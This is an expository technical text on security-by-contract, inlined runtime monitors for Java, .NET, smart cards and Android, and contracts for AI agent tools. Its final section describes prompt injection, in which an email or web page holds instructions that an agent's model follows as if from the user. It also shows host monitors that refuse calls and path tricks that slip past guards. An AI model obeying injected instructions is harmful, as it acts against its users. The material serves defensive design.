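Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2010) describe a design in which the application needs no outside program to enforce the policy while it runs. The inliner replaces each security-relevant call with a block of bytecode containing the policy's guards and updates. Their tool was for Java, but they write that the technique works equally well for .NET, the platform of the chess game.

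Take the policy that limits a run to 1,000 bytes of network traffic. Somewhere in the game is a line that sends a move:

```
int n = socket.Send(move);
```

After inlining, it would look roughly like this if someone translated the bytecode back into source code:

```
int n;
lock (SecState) {
  Socket target = socket;
  byte[] data = move;

  if (data == null) { }
  else if (SecState.total + data.Length <= 1000) { }
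  else { Exit(-1); }

  n = target.Send(data);

  SecState.total = SecState.total + n;
}
```

`SecState` is a new class that the inliner adds to the program to hold the policy's variables. The game's own code never refers to this class, so the game cannot change the total by accident. The `if` and `else if` lines are the two guards of the `BEFORE` clause, and their braces are empty because that clause updates nothing. The last line is the `AFTER` clause. The lock makes other threads wait until the block has finished before they send anything. If `Send` throws an exception, the block releases the lock and passes the exception on to the game.

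If every move takes its full 20 bytes, `Exit` runs on the 51st. The game works normally for 50 moves, then closes without explanation when the player makes her next move. Her opponent's device keeps waiting for a move.

### Ending the program or cancelling the call

The .NET and Java ME monitors cancel only the forbidden call and let the application continue. A chess program that received an error could tell the player what had happened, save the board, and even offer to finish the game by text message, since the 1,000-byte policy does not restrict messages. But without code to handle the error, the game would still crash on the 51st move.

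Ending the application and cancelling the forbidden call both keep the phone within its policy, because the call never happens and the monitor checks every later call. When the monitor ends an application, the program has done only what it would have done unmonitored. But after a cancelled call, the application may go on to do things it would never have done without the monitor. For example, the chess game may send 50 moves over the network and the rest by text message, which no run of the original game does.

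An owner who suspects an application is malicious has some reason to end it rather than cancel the forbidden call, because a program that keeps running can try one call after another to find out what the policy allows. Cancelling the call is less disruptive for a benign program that has merely reached a limit, like HappyBirthday. The correctness proofs cover only monitors that end the program.

### What correct inlining means

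Dam and colleagues start from three requirements that were already standard. Write *B* for the set of event sequences that the original program can produce, *B*′ for those that the inlined program can produce, and *P* for those that the policy accepts. The sequences here include all calls to the system library and returns from it, even those that the policy doesn't mention. For every program, an inliner should be:

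- secure: *B*′ ⊆ *P* (the inlined program never violates the policy)
- conservative: *B*′ ⊆ *B* (the monitor adds no new behaviour)
- transparent: *B* ∩ *P* ⊆ *B*′ (the monitor removes no permitted behaviour)

Together they require *B*′ = *B* ∩ *P*, so the inlined program does exactly what the original could do within the policy.

None of the three properties is enough alone. An inliner that made every program exit at once would be secure and conservative but useless, while one that changed nothing would be conservative and transparent but enforce nothing. A monitor that cancels calls is not conservative in this sense, as the chess game's switch to text messages shows.

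### The proof for one thread

Aktug and colleagues proved security for Java programs with a single thread. Their proof has four steps.

In monitoring without inlining, the program and the policy's automaton run side by side, and the automaton makes a transition at each security-relevant call or return. The program obeys the policy if and only if, in every possible run, the automaton always has a transition for the next event.

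The second step embeds the automaton in the program as a ghost monitor made of annotations. Aktug and colleagues prove that the ghost state is defined at every security-relevant call if and only if the program obeys the policy.

Further annotations require the embedded monitor to match the ghost monitor at every call and method boundary. This works only if the method that makes a call also does the monitor's bookkeeping for that call. If an inliner approved a fixed series of five calls with a single check at the start, its programs would fail this requirement even if they were safe. The restriction allows a checker to examine each method separately.

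Last, they show that their inliner keeps the two states equal. In the chess example, both monitors add *n* to their totals when `Send` returns *n*, so the totals are equal afterwards exactly when they were equal before. As in the proofs for the phone, this equality guarantees that the program obeys the policy.

Where a policy has an `EXCEPTIONAL` clause, the inliner puts a new exception handler ahead of all the program's own. This handler catches any exception the call throws, runs the clause and rethrows it, so the program's handlers work as before.

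The proof does not cover conservativity or transparency, so even an inliner that made every program exit immediately would satisfy its conclusion. The proof also applies to any inliner that fits a written description, but the tool the researchers built from it could still contain bugs. This is a good reason to check each inlined program individually, as Dam and Lundblad later did on the phone itself.

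### Why threads are harder

In a multithreaded program, the monitor needs the lock because otherwise two threads could both pass a guard before either raised the counter.

But a lock can change what the program around it does. Dam and colleagues show this with a small example, here with shorter names. Both variables, *x* and *y*, start at zero, and A, B and C are security-relevant calls:

```
Thread 1        Thread 2

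x = 1           seen = y
call A          call B
y = 1           if seen == 1 and x == 0: call C
```

Java lets compilers and processors reorder memory operations that look independent within a single thread, because this makes programs much faster. If the calls do very little, thread 2 may therefore see the new value of *y* but the old value of *x*, and make call C, even though thread 1's code sets *x* first.

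If an inliner puts a lock around each call, Java no longer permits this reordering across the calls, so C can never happen. A policy that allows three calls allows the run with C, so the inliner has removed permitted behaviour and is not transparent. Without the lock, the inliner would not be secure. The thesis *Inlined Reference Monitors* concludes more generally that no monitor for multithreaded Java can be both secure and entirely transparent.

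Losing call C would matter little. Java permits that run but never guarantees it, so a program that relied on it would already fail on many phones. But transparency was the requirement that ruled out useless inliners, such as one that makes every program exit. Without it, the researchers needed another way to state that a monitor doesn't change the behaviour of programs that obey the policy.

### Stopping only at a violation

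Their first replacement, strong conservativity, concerns complete runs. A run is complete if it goes on forever, if the program exits, or if all its threads are stuck waiting for locks. An inliner is strongly conservative if every complete run of the inlined program is also a complete run of the original, cut off just before the first forbidden event if there is one. In symbols, with *B*ᶜ and *B*′ᶜ for the sequences from complete runs,

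*B*′ᶜ ⊆ trunc(*B*ᶜ),

where trunc shortens each sequence to its longest beginning that the policy accepts. Any inliner that meets this condition is also secure and conservative.

The program with two threads has the complete runs AB, BA, ABC and BAC. After inlining, only AB and BA remain. Both were complete runs of the original, so the inliner passes the test although it isn't transparent. HappyBirthday passes too, because on a day with six birthdays the inlined program stops after five greetings, where the policy cuts off the original run. An inliner that made every program exit immediately would fail, since Weather, for example, has no complete run in which it does nothing, and its first message doesn't violate the policy.

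The condition is still rather weak. Dam and colleagues give the example of a program whose complete runs are AC and ABC, under a policy that forbids C. An inlined version that always does A and then stops is strongly conservative, because A is the part of AC before the violation, but it never makes the permitted call B. The condition guarantees that some run of the original program would have broken the policy at that point, but not that the current run was about to break it.

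They proved that their inliner is strongly conservative under two assumptions. The first is that the Java virtual machine, the program that executes the bytecode, never throws an internal error. The Java specification allows such errors at any time, for instance when the machine runs out of memory while compiling a method. An error during an inlined block could leave a message sent but not counted, so the inliner catches the error and ends the program. This is secure, but it can end a program that has not violated the policy.

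The other assumption, which matters more in practice, is that security-relevant methods never block. The inliner holds its lock for the whole of each call. Dam and colleagues give the example of a method that makes each of two threads wait until the other has also called it. The first thread takes the lock and waits inside the method, the second waits for the lock, and neither can continue. A policy on receiving data could deadlock the chess game in the same way. One thread would hold the lock while waiting for the opponent's move, and another would need the lock to send the player's own move, which the opponent is waiting for.

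More can be proved for programs whose threads properly coordinate their access to shared variables. If the security-relevant methods never block, the inliner keeps all permitted behaviour except the order in which overlapping calls return. The policy must also not depend on that order, meaning that whenever it accepts a sequence, it must also accept the version in which each return directly follows its call.

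### Policies that do not depend on timing

An inliner can avoid these deadlocks by taking the lock to check the `BEFORE` clause, releasing it while the call runs, and taking it again for the `AFTER` clause, as Erlingsson's original inliner for PSLang did. This also lets slow calls overlap, but Dam and colleagues point out that the method is sound only for race-free policies, which they describe as insensitive to the order of concurrent events.

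The 1,000-byte policy is not race-free, because it raises the total only when `Send` returns. Suppose the total is 980 and two threads each send 20 bytes. If the first call returns before the second begins, the policy forbids the second. If the second begins before the first returns, the total is still 980, so the policy allows both calls and the game sends 1,020 bytes. Holding the lock throughout the call prevents the second case, which is one reason Dam and colleagues did so in 2010.

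The policy's author could remove the problem by adding the message's length in the `BEFORE` clause, but the total would then include failed messages too. Only the sum of the lengths would matter, and it is the same in any order. The monitor could check the limit and raise the total in one locked step, then release the lock before the game sends anything.

A rule against sending data after reading the phone's memory is harder to repair because it depends on the order of events. The monitor's code runs before or after a call, not at the same instant, so one thread could pass the check for sending, a second could read the memory, and the first could then send. The monitor would miss this violation, which could be serious because the second thread might have copied private data into the array that the first was about to send. To prevent this, the monitor would have to make the second thread wait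 until the message had been sent. But the policy allows a program to start reading while an earlier message is still being sent, so making the thread wait would block permitted behaviour.

Dam and colleagues showed in 2014 that no inliner can be both secure and transparent for a policy outside the race-free class. For race-free policies, they built an inliner that is secure, conservative and transparent, and applied it to several practical policies. Their transparency claim presumably excludes programs like the one with call C, where any lock removes a permitted run.

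An owner whose rule is not race-free must therefore either rewrite the rule or accept that the monitor will sometimes make threads wait. For limits on money and data traffic, rewriting is usually possible and has few drawbacks.

### What inlining costs

Dam, Jacobs and colleagues tried their 2010 inliner on four Java ME applications from the S3MS case studies. They ran the inliner on a desktop computer with a 1.83 GHz processor.

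| | Image sharing | Snake | Traffic reporter | Battleships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Send only the file the user last approved | Send nothing after reading the phone's memory | Connect only to Yahoo's map service | Send a limited number of text messages |
| Security-relevant calls in the code | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Original size | 35.2 kB | 23.2 kB | 196.2 kB | 81.8 kB |
| Increase in size | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
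| Time for inlining | 0.56 s | 0.48 s | 1.80 s | 1.25 s |

The researchers report that the inliner enforced all four policies. Each monitor adds only a few hundred bytes because each application has few calls to protect. Dam and Lundblad later reported larger files, larger additions and longer inlining times for Snake and the traffic reporter, so the figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Neither set includes the time a phone would need to do the rewriting itself.

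The image-sharing policy has far too many states for matching, but the monitor only has to store the last file name the user approved.

Snake's policy shows a weakness of monitoring only the order of events. The game can submit a player's score to a server, but the monitor blocks this if the game has already read anything from memory, even its own settings, because the monitor can't determine whether the outgoing data is related to what the game read. *Inlined Reference Monitors* proposes fixing this by combining an inlined monitor with taint tracking, which follows data through a program.

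Dam and colleagues measured the monitor's runtime overhead on a Sony Ericsson W810i phone, using a loop that calls an empty method a million times. The policy had one `BEFORE` and one `AFTER` clause for the method, with two guards each. The loop took 407 milliseconds without the monitor and 1,358 with it, so the monitor added 951 nanoseconds per call. That more than triples the time for an empty method, but real security-relevant methods send messages or open connections, which takes thousands of times longer. At 951 nanoseconds per call, all the checks in a 50-move chess game would take about 50 microseconds.

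The measurement supports their conclusion that the checks themselves take almost no time, at least for short policies. The .NET monitor, which must consult a separate component at each call, may well be slower. Desmet and colleagues call its effect on performance small, but they give no figures.

The loop did not measure how long threads wait for each other. If the policy covered the download method and the monitor held its lock throughout each call, an application that downloads three files at once would have to download them one after another. Dam and colleagues acknowledge that this could seriously slow some programs. They suggest dividing the policy's variables into groups with separate locks, so that a text message in the chess game, for example, would not have to wait for a network call. This would not help the three downloads, because they all need the same lock.

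## Adapting the procedure to smart cards, Android and connected devices

The S3MS monitors add very little overhead on a phone, but a smart card lacks the computing power for complex checks while an application runs. Researchers at Trento therefore adapted security-by-contract so that the card does all its checking before installation and refuses any application that fails. Later versions for Android and for household devices changed other steps.

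### Contracts small enough for a smart card

A smart card can hold applications from several providers, such as an electronic purse and a ticketing application for public transport. Java Card, a reduced version of Java for such cards, lets providers add applications after the customer has received the card. A firewall separates the applications, but each can offer services, which are methods that others may call through the firewall. For example, the ticketing application can call one of the purse's methods to pay a fare.

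In *Security-by-contract for the future internet*, Massacci, Piessens and Siahaan (2009) expected smart cards in phones and wallets to run web servers, and argued that such cards would need contracts. Two years later, security concerns had helped to freeze development of Java Card 3.0. In *Load Time Security Verification. The Claim Checker*, Gadyatskaya, Lostal and Massacci (2011) designed their system for version 2.2.2, which deployed cards were using.

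On those cards, the purse normally protects itself with a check in its own code. When another application asks for access, the purse looks at its identifier and decides whether to hand over a reference to an object. An application that gets the reference can call every service in that object, and can pass the reference on to others. The Trento contract instead controls each service separately. It contains:

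- the services that the application provides
- the services that it may call
- the applications that may use each of its own services
- the called services that it cannot function without

The first two entries describe the code, and the other two are the provider's demands. The card's policy consists of the contracts from all installed applications. Unlike Alice, who could set her own limit on text messages, a cardholder has no say in this policy.

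Suppose the purse provides a service named `pay` and authorises only the ticketing application to use it. If a user tries to load a game that calls `pay`, the card rejects the game. The card also rejects the ticketing application if there is no purse, because the application is useless to a customer who can't buy tickets.

The card performs these steps when a new application arrives:

1. The installer saves the file in memory.
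2. The claim checker extracts the contract from the file and compares it with the code.
3. The policy checker compares the contract with those of the installed applications.
4. If both checks succeed, the card installs the application and adds its contract to the policy. Otherwise it deletes the file.

In S3MS, step 2 required a certifier with a powerful computer or a developer who could supply a proof. A card can do it because only one bytecode instruction, `invokeinterface`, can call a service through the firewall, and that instruction contains the numbers that identify the service. The claim checker reads the code once, collects these numbers and compares them with the contract. It doesn't have to work out which branches the program will take or how often a loop will run, since a program can only call services whose call instructions appear in its code. Gadyatskaya and colleagues use this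 argument to prove that an accepted application never calls an undeclared service. They assume that a correct compiler produced the bytecode and that nobody has tampered with it since.

An S3MS contract may allow more than the application does, but the claim checker requires the declared services to match those in the code exactly, so it rejects an application that declares even one extra service.

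These simplifications removed most of what ConSpec can express. A contract on the card has no variables and no order of events, so the purse's provider can decide who may call `pay` but can't limit the number of payments or allow them only after some other event. The check also ignores indirect calls. If the ticketing application lets the game use one of its services, and that service calls `pay`, the card accepts the game even though the purse's provider never authorised it. Gadyatskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider such chains or collusion between applications. A rival technique could detect them, but the card no longer has the code in a checkable form after installation, so the technique has to store much more data about each method, and they doubt that this data would fit on a card.

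Memory was the main constraint. The compiled claim checker takes up about 6.4 KB of a 20 to 30 KB budget, on a chip with 72 KB of rewritable memory. It also uses 255 bytes of the roughly 4.6 KB of RAM as a working buffer. The policy has to fit into another 255-byte buffer, which the checker and the applications use to exchange data, so the prototype supports only four applications with up to eight services each.

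These figures show that the program is small enough for a card, but not that it works on one. The researchers had no access to a real card's platform software, so they tested the claim checker elsewhere, and their memory count excludes the functions that locate the parts of an application file. They published no running times. The policy checker had already run on a card as an ordinary application, but the claim checker has to read other applications' code, which requires the manufacturer's cooperation. The researchers planned to validate the system with the card maker Gemalto.

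### Android without the developer's contract

For Android, researchers removed the contract from the procedure. Many companies let employees use their own phones for work ("bring your own device", or BYOD). These companies have security policies, but the developers of ordinary Android applications don't supply contracts. *Enabling BYOD Through Secure Meta-market* (Armando, Costa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a server that stands between the employees' phones and the public application store. When an employee requests an application, the server fetches it from the store, derives a model of its behaviour from the code and checks the model against the company's policy.

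| | S3MS | Java Card | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the application | Its developer | Its developer | The company's server |
| Evidence that the description fits the code | Signature or proof | Check on the card | The server derives it from the code |
| Where matching happens | On the phone | On the card | On the server |
| If the match fails | Add a monitor | Reject the application | Add a monitor |

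Massacci and Siahaan's idea is to derive a bound for an application that has no contract. This is more practical on a server, which can reuse the results.

To build the model, the server draws a graph of the possible paths through each method. It keeps only the calls named in the policy and the messages that applications send each other. It then turns the graphs into a state machine and uses the model checker Spin to search for a forbidden sequence. If Spin finds none, the phone installs the application unchanged. Otherwise, the server marks the application and the phone adds a monitor before installing it.

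The server needs no signature or proof from the developer, but the company has to trust the program that extracts the model. If that program overlooks an execution path, the model is incomplete and an application that violates the policy can pass the check. In *Automatic security verification of mobile app configurations*, Costa, Merlo and colleagues (2016) admit that one of their simplifications, removing replies that Android would never deliver, relies on Android's documentation rather than a proof.

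*Android Security & Secure Meta-Markets* (Armando, 2013) gives results for 20 popular applications. Eleven passed, including Gmail, WhatsApp and Firefox. Seven failed, including Facebook, Skype and Instagram, and Spin ran out of time on two versions of Angry Birds. If the server treats an unfinished check as a failure, 9 of the 20 need a monitor. The 20 were an excerpt from a larger test, so this share is only a rough guide.

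The times appear to be in milliseconds. If so, Spin took at most 1.5 seconds for each application it finished, and stopped after about a minute on the other two without finishing. Rewriting an application to add the monitor took longer, almost four minutes for Amazon Kindle. Kindle had passed and didn't need a monitor, but users might have a long wait for a large application that does need one.

Jeff Foster's group at the University of Maryland also rewrote Android applications. Their tool, which Foster describes in the proceedings of the *7th Workshop on Bytecode Semantics, Verification, Analysis and Transformation* (2012), makes an application use sensitive functions through a restricted interface. This let the group replace Android's broad permissions with narrower ones on unmodified phones. The rewritten applications, all popular free ones, ran largely as expected.

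### When two harmless applications break a rule together

In S3MS, a phone that matched each contract separately could not enforce a limit on all its applications together. This problem became more serious on Android, where applications routinely pass data to each other. For example, an application without permission to download a file can have a browser download it.

Checking all installed applications as one large system is correct in principle, but the number of combined states grows exponentially. Costa and colleagues avoid some of this growth with partial model checking, which works the behaviour of an installed application into the policy. If *t*₁ is the model of an installed application, *t*₂ the model of a new one and *φ* the policy, then

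*t*₁ and *t*₂ together satisfy *φ* exactly when *t*₂ alone satisfies *φ* // *t*₁.

Here *φ* // *t*₁ is what remains of the policy once the server has taken the first application into account. Suppose Alice allows five text messages a day from all her applications together. After she installs Weather, which may send one a day, the remaining policy allows the others four. The next application only has to satisfy this remaining policy, so the server doesn't need to examine Weather again. If Alice deletes Weather, though, the server has to recompute the policy, or Weather's message stays reserved.

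The remaining policy can be longer than the original, so the server simplifies it after each installation. In the experiments, Costa and colleagues drew six random sets of 30 applications from more than 800 popular free ones, and built up each set one application at a time. Partial model checking made some checks up to a thousand times faster, and raised the size at which every configuration exceeded the 20-minute limit from 12 applications to 21. But Costa and colleagues put the average number of applications on a phone at 26, so the improved method could not handle a typical phone within the limit.

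They based their test policy on the White House's guidelines for employees' own devices. It has three rules: never download business data to the device, always delete sensitive data stored there, and never transfer data to devices that don't belong to the agency. They wrote the policy in ConSpec, and the main part of the first rule looks like this, with shorter names:

```
BEFORE URL.openConnection()
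PERFORM
  this.equals(agencyUrl) -> { connected = true; }
  ELSE -> { skip; }

BEFORE FileOutputStream.write(int i)
PERFORM
  !connected -> { skip; }
```

Whenever a program creates an address that contains "agency.gov/", another clause stores it in `agencyUrl`. The rule on transfers uses the same `connected` variable to block Bluetooth.

The policy is both too strict and too weak. Nothing sets `connected` back to false, so an application that has contacted the agency can't write to a file for the rest of the run, even to save its own settings. Because `agencyUrl` holds only one address, an application can also get around the policy by creating two different agency addresses, opening the first and then saving what it downloads.

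The policy also goes beyond the original ConSpec by storing an object, testing whether one string contains another, and satisfying the rule on deletion by having Android delete each temporary file when the program ends.

Costa and colleagues tested how well the method detects violations by pairing each of ten applications that use the network with each of ten that use Bluetooth. They chose applications likely to break the rules. The prototype flagged 38 of the 100 pairs, and manual inspection showed that 13 of these were false alarms. In some of the false alarms, an application connected only to Google's advertising server, which the model could not distinguish from an arbitrary address. In others, the two applications could not exchange data.

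One of the real violations involved the Dolphin browser and a utility named Bluetooth Transfer Any File. Dolphin can open a page on the agency's site, and its "Share" button can pass the page to the utility, which sends it to any nearby device. Neither application breaks the policy on its own. The researchers did not search for violations among the 62 pairs that passed, so the test gives a false-alarm rate of about a third but no rate of missed violations.

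*Developing a NATO BYOD security policy* (Armando, Costa and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, turns the guidelines of NATO's communications agency into a policy for personal devices. Few phone owners could write a formal policy, but a large organisation already has written rules and can pay someone to formalise them.

### Household devices

*IoT Security Configurability with Security-by-Contract* (Giaretta, Dragoni and Massacci, 2019) applies contracts to connected devices. Household devices often lack the computing power to check each other, so a fog node, a more powerful computer nearby such as a home gateway, does the matching. Each device carries a contract that describes the services it provides and requires, much like a Java Card contract, and the fog node stores the network's policy. The paper uses a smart home example to show how the check could prevent information leaks and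 unexpected chains of events between devices.

An internet standard from the same year, Manufacturer Usage Description, uses a simpler declaration. The manufacturer publishes a file listing the network connections a device needs, and the home or office network can block all others. Nobody has to analyse the device's code, because its traffic passes through equipment the owner controls. If the file leaves out a necessary connection, the device stops working properly, which gives the manufacturer a reason to correct it.

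### False declarations

The 2010 trust system of Costa, Dragoni and colleagues penalises a provider whose application breaks its contract. The penalty can't undo the violation, and it works only if a dishonest provider can't easily return under a new name.

Aldini, La Marra and colleagues extended security-by-contract with probabilities in *Ask A(n)Droid to Tell You the Odds*. Their Android system uses statistics and probabilistic model checking to estimate an application's behaviour while it runs. It targets new kinds of malware and repackaged applications, which are altered copies of legitimate ones.

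No application store has ever required contracts, so it is hard to predict how often developers would write false ones. The closest evidence comes from two simpler declarations, Android's permissions and Apple's privacy labels.

An Android application lists the permissions it needs in a manifest, a file included with the application. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues compared these lists with the functions that 940 applications called. About a third of the applications requested permissions they didn't need. The researchers found signs that developers tried to request only the necessary permissions, but that poor documentation misled them. This supports Desmet and colleagues' worry that writing an accurate contract takes detailed technical knowledge.

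Apple's privacy labels, introduced in 2020, show users what data an application collects. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 1,687 iPhone applications. At least 276 of them, or 16 percent, sent data that their labels did not declare. The researchers started the applications but did not use them, so the real share was probably higher.

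A surplus permission resembles a contract that is true but too generous, while an incomplete label resembles a false contract.

Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. Android refuses a protected call if the application lacks the permission, so a developer who forgets one usually notices in testing, while a surplus permission causes no trouble. An iPhone application could still send data that its privacy label omitted. The two studies measured different things on different systems, eleven years apart, so comparing them can't prove that enforcement is the cause. But they suggest that developers are much less likely to leave something out of a declaration if the device enforces it.

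### What reached products

Products did adopt declarations shipped with applications, but in a much weaker form than S3MS proposed. An Android manifest can declare that an application uses the internet, but not that it sends at most five messages a day or stops using the network after reading the address book. Phone owners also had to compare the declarations with a policy themselves. In 2013, as Armando pointed out, users had to accept all of an application's permissions to install it, and it was doubtful whether they understood them. Since 2015, Android has prompted users for the most sensitive permissions while the application runs, which is closer to Java ME's prompts than to automatic matching.

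Organisations check applications before installation, but usually for general security problems rather than against a contract. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the AppVet system for the military, which had tested thousands of applications and exposed many vulnerabilities, according to Route Fifty's *AppVet speeds mobile devices, apps to the battlefield* (2014). It cut the time for testing an application to hours. Vetting in companies remained slow, labour-intensive and expensive, according to Peck and Northern (2016), of the research organisation MITRE.

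Rewriting is also used commercially. Microsoft's Intune App Wrapping Tool modifies a company's own applications to enforce the company's management rules, such as those on copying data. Like the S3MS inliner, it doesn't need the source code, but companies choose from a set of restrictions instead of writing automata.

Formal contracts, automatic matching and proofs that a phone can check seem to have stayed in research prototypes. One likely reason is that platforms found a simpler way to protect data from applications that nobody has analysed. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) explains that an open platform could not rely on restricting where applications come from, so Android had to limit how much control any installed application could gain. For company phones, Google (2023) describes separate profiles for work and personal data. If an employee's games can't reach the company's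 files, the company has much less need to know what the games do.

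## Writing a contract for an AI agent's tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling functions, known as tools. The application that runs the agent, called the host, gives the model a list of tools, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Keeping applications away from private data is less useful with an AI agent, because people connect agents to their files and mail on purpose.

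Many tools come from developers the user doesn't know. A tool server is a program that offers functions to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that public marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills and that the major ones require no security review. In July 2026, a campaign of malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole cloud credentials and other keys from developers' computers.

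### What tools declare today

When a host asks an MCP server for its tools, the server returns a list of declarations. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema for the arguments. An output schema and a few hints about behaviour are optional. A function for mailing colleagues at a company named Gamma might have this declaration:

```
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Send a mail to a colleague",
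  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "user":   { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[a-z]+$" },
      "domain": { "type": "string", "const": "gamma.example" },
      "text":   { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["user", "domain", "text"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
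  }
}
```

An input schema resembles a ConSpec clause without state. It can restrict the domain to `gamma.example`, and its patterns can test what a ConSpec guard cannot, such as whether a user name contains only letters. The `additionalProperties` line rules out extra arguments, such as one that sends a hidden copy to another address. But a schema covers one call at a time, so it cannot limit an agent to 20 mails or require it to read a file first.

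MCP's four behaviour hints indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed environment. If the server omits a hint, it defaults to the most cautious value. The table lists who has to act on each part of a declaration under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

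| Part of the declaration | Server's duty | Host's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Input schema | Must validate all inputs | None, but it may check them too |
| Output schema | Must return results that fit | Should check the results |
| Behaviour hints | None | Must not trust them unless it trusts the server |

Most of the binding requirements fall on the server, whose honesty is in doubt. Apart from rules about format, a host doesn't have to enforce any part of a declaration. The specification only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call and that the host ask before sensitive operations.

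In a blog post on the protocol's hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a host's decisions, from contracts, which something has to enforce. They want declarations that are useful only when true to go in the authorisation layer or the runtime, not among the hints. S3MS used the word "contract" for the declaration itself.

Skills declare less, since the required header of a skill file gives only a name and a description of when to use the skill, and the rest is free text. According to Li and colleagues, the specification doesn't provide for enforcing the capabilities that a skill declares. The same skill can run in a sandbox in one product and with the user's full rights in another. Users also can't judge whether a sandbox is strict enough, because a skill doesn't have to state what it needs.

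ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023, used an earlier, stricter format. Each plugin had a manifest that listed its operations and the types of their arguments. The model could call only those operations, and every plugin was reviewed before publication. Li and colleagues consider plugins the only widely deployed extension mechanism whose manifest limited it to a declared set of actions. The manifest did limit the calls the model could make, but not what the provider's server did with the data it received. Few developers and users took up plugins, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

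### The tool's code and the agent's calls

A contract for a tool could limit what the tool's own code does after a call, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It could also limit the calls the agent makes, including their order and number. These two types of limit need different kinds of evidence.

The tool's code is a fixed program, much like a mobile application. If it runs on the user's computer, a certifier can analyse it and sign it together with its contract, or the host can add a monitor. But many tool servers run on the provider's computers. The provider can change the program there at any time, so a signature on the code cannot show which program is answering the calls.

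An agent's model chooses each call based on everything it has read so far, rather than following a fixed program. It may have read a stranger's email or web page, which can contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user. This attack is known as prompt injection. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) therefore treats a skill's scripts and the model separately. An analyser can examine the scripts, but for the model the paper relies only on the host's ability to intercept each call before carrying it out.

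In the notation used for phones, *B* is the set of event sequences a program can produce and *C* is the set its contract allows. For an agent's calls, the cautious assumption is that *B* contains every sequence the tools would accept. *B* ⊆ *C* is then false for any contract that restricts these calls. A monitor in the host can make it true by refusing any call that would take the sequence outside *C*. An S3MS developer could build a similar monitor into an application, but here the host has to supply it.

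Testing is another source of evidence. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes writing contracts that list acceptable outcomes and prohibitions, and releasing an agent only if it keeps the safety rules in every repeated trial. These trials help catch accidental changes in behavior when a company replaces the model. They are weaker evidence that an agent will resist prompt injection, because an attacker can look for situations that nobody tested.

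Unlike a phone application, an agent needs a monitor even after a successful match, so matching serves a different purpose. It lets users find out in advance whether the policy might stop the agent halfway through a task, for example after it has sent half of the invoices. The monitor adds very little delay. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured less than a millisecond for an ordinary policy check, whereas each new attempt by the model after a refusal took about 4 to 11 seconds.

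The monitor also has to keep a record of earlier calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, so a server can no longer use the connection to identify which calls belong together. All of an agent's calls pass through the host, so it is the natural place for a counter. A gateway between host and server could do part of the monitoring, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) release puts the called tool's name in a header, which the gateway can check without reading the whole message.

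### A contract for an invoice tool

Suppose Gamma's accounts department uses an agent to send invoices to the colleagues who must approve them. The agent's invoice tool can read files and send mail. The developer wants to declare that the tool reads only files in the invoice folder, mails only company addresses after reading one, and sends at most 20 mails per run.

The obvious clause for reading tests how the path begins:

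```
BEFORE Files.Read(string path)
PERFORM
  path.startsWith("/invoices/") -> { read = true; }
```

This test does not keep the agent in the folder. In a file path, two dots stand for the folder above, so `/invoices/../payroll/salaries.pdf` passes the test and leads to the payroll folder. A ConSpec guard can't search the path for dots.

A host can solve this by working out which file the path leads to before it evaluates the guard. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) makes this one of eight requirements for a runtime that controls tool calls. The code that opens the file has to determine its real location, and nothing the caller writes may override the result. Checking the real location also covers a link inside the invoice folder that points to a file elsewhere. A simpler measure is to split the path into a folder and a file name and use the input schema to forbid slashes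 in the file name, although this stops only the two dots and not the link.

The part of a mail address that matters is the domain, which comes at the end. A ConSpec guard can't test how a string ends, so the domain has to be a separate argument. Even in a language with such a test, a check for addresses ending in `gamma.example` would also accept one at `notgamma.example`, unless the check included the @ sign.

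Splitting the address creates a new risk. If the tool joins the two parts with an @ sign, the user name `thief@rival.example,anna` produces two addresses, one of them outside the company. The pattern in the input schema prevents this by allowing only letters. With these changes, the contract is:

```
SCOPE Session

SECURITY STATE
  bool read = false;
  int mails = 0;

BEFORE Files.Read(string folder, string file)
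PERFORM
  folder.equals("/invoices") -> { read = true; }

BEFORE Mail.Send(string user, string domain, string text)
PERFORM
  read && domain.equals("gamma.example") && mails < 20
    -> { mails = mails + 1; }

BEFORE Web.Post(string site, string text)
PERFORM
  false -> { skip; }
```

The counter goes up before each mail because an agent may make several calls at once. Without the last clause, the contract would place no limit on posting to the web.

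A contract also works only if everyone uses the same function names. On a phone, all applications called the same system library, so `Sms.Send` meant the same thing in every contract and policy. Tool servers choose their own names, and MCP recommends only that names be unique within one server. One server may offer `send_mail` and another `deliver`, and a policy that limits the first function has no effect on the second. Someone has to map every function to a common event such as `Mail.Send`, and the policy won't cover any function they miss.

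Gamma's host has a more generous policy. It also allows the agent to read templates, and it permits 50 mails:

```
SCOPE Session

SECURITY STATE
  int sent = 0;

BEFORE Files.Read(string folder, string file)
PERFORM
  folder.equals("/invoices") -> { skip; }
  folder.equals("/templates") -> { skip; }

BEFORE Mail.Send(string user, string domain, string text)
PERFORM
  domain.equals("gamma.example") && sent < 50
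    -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

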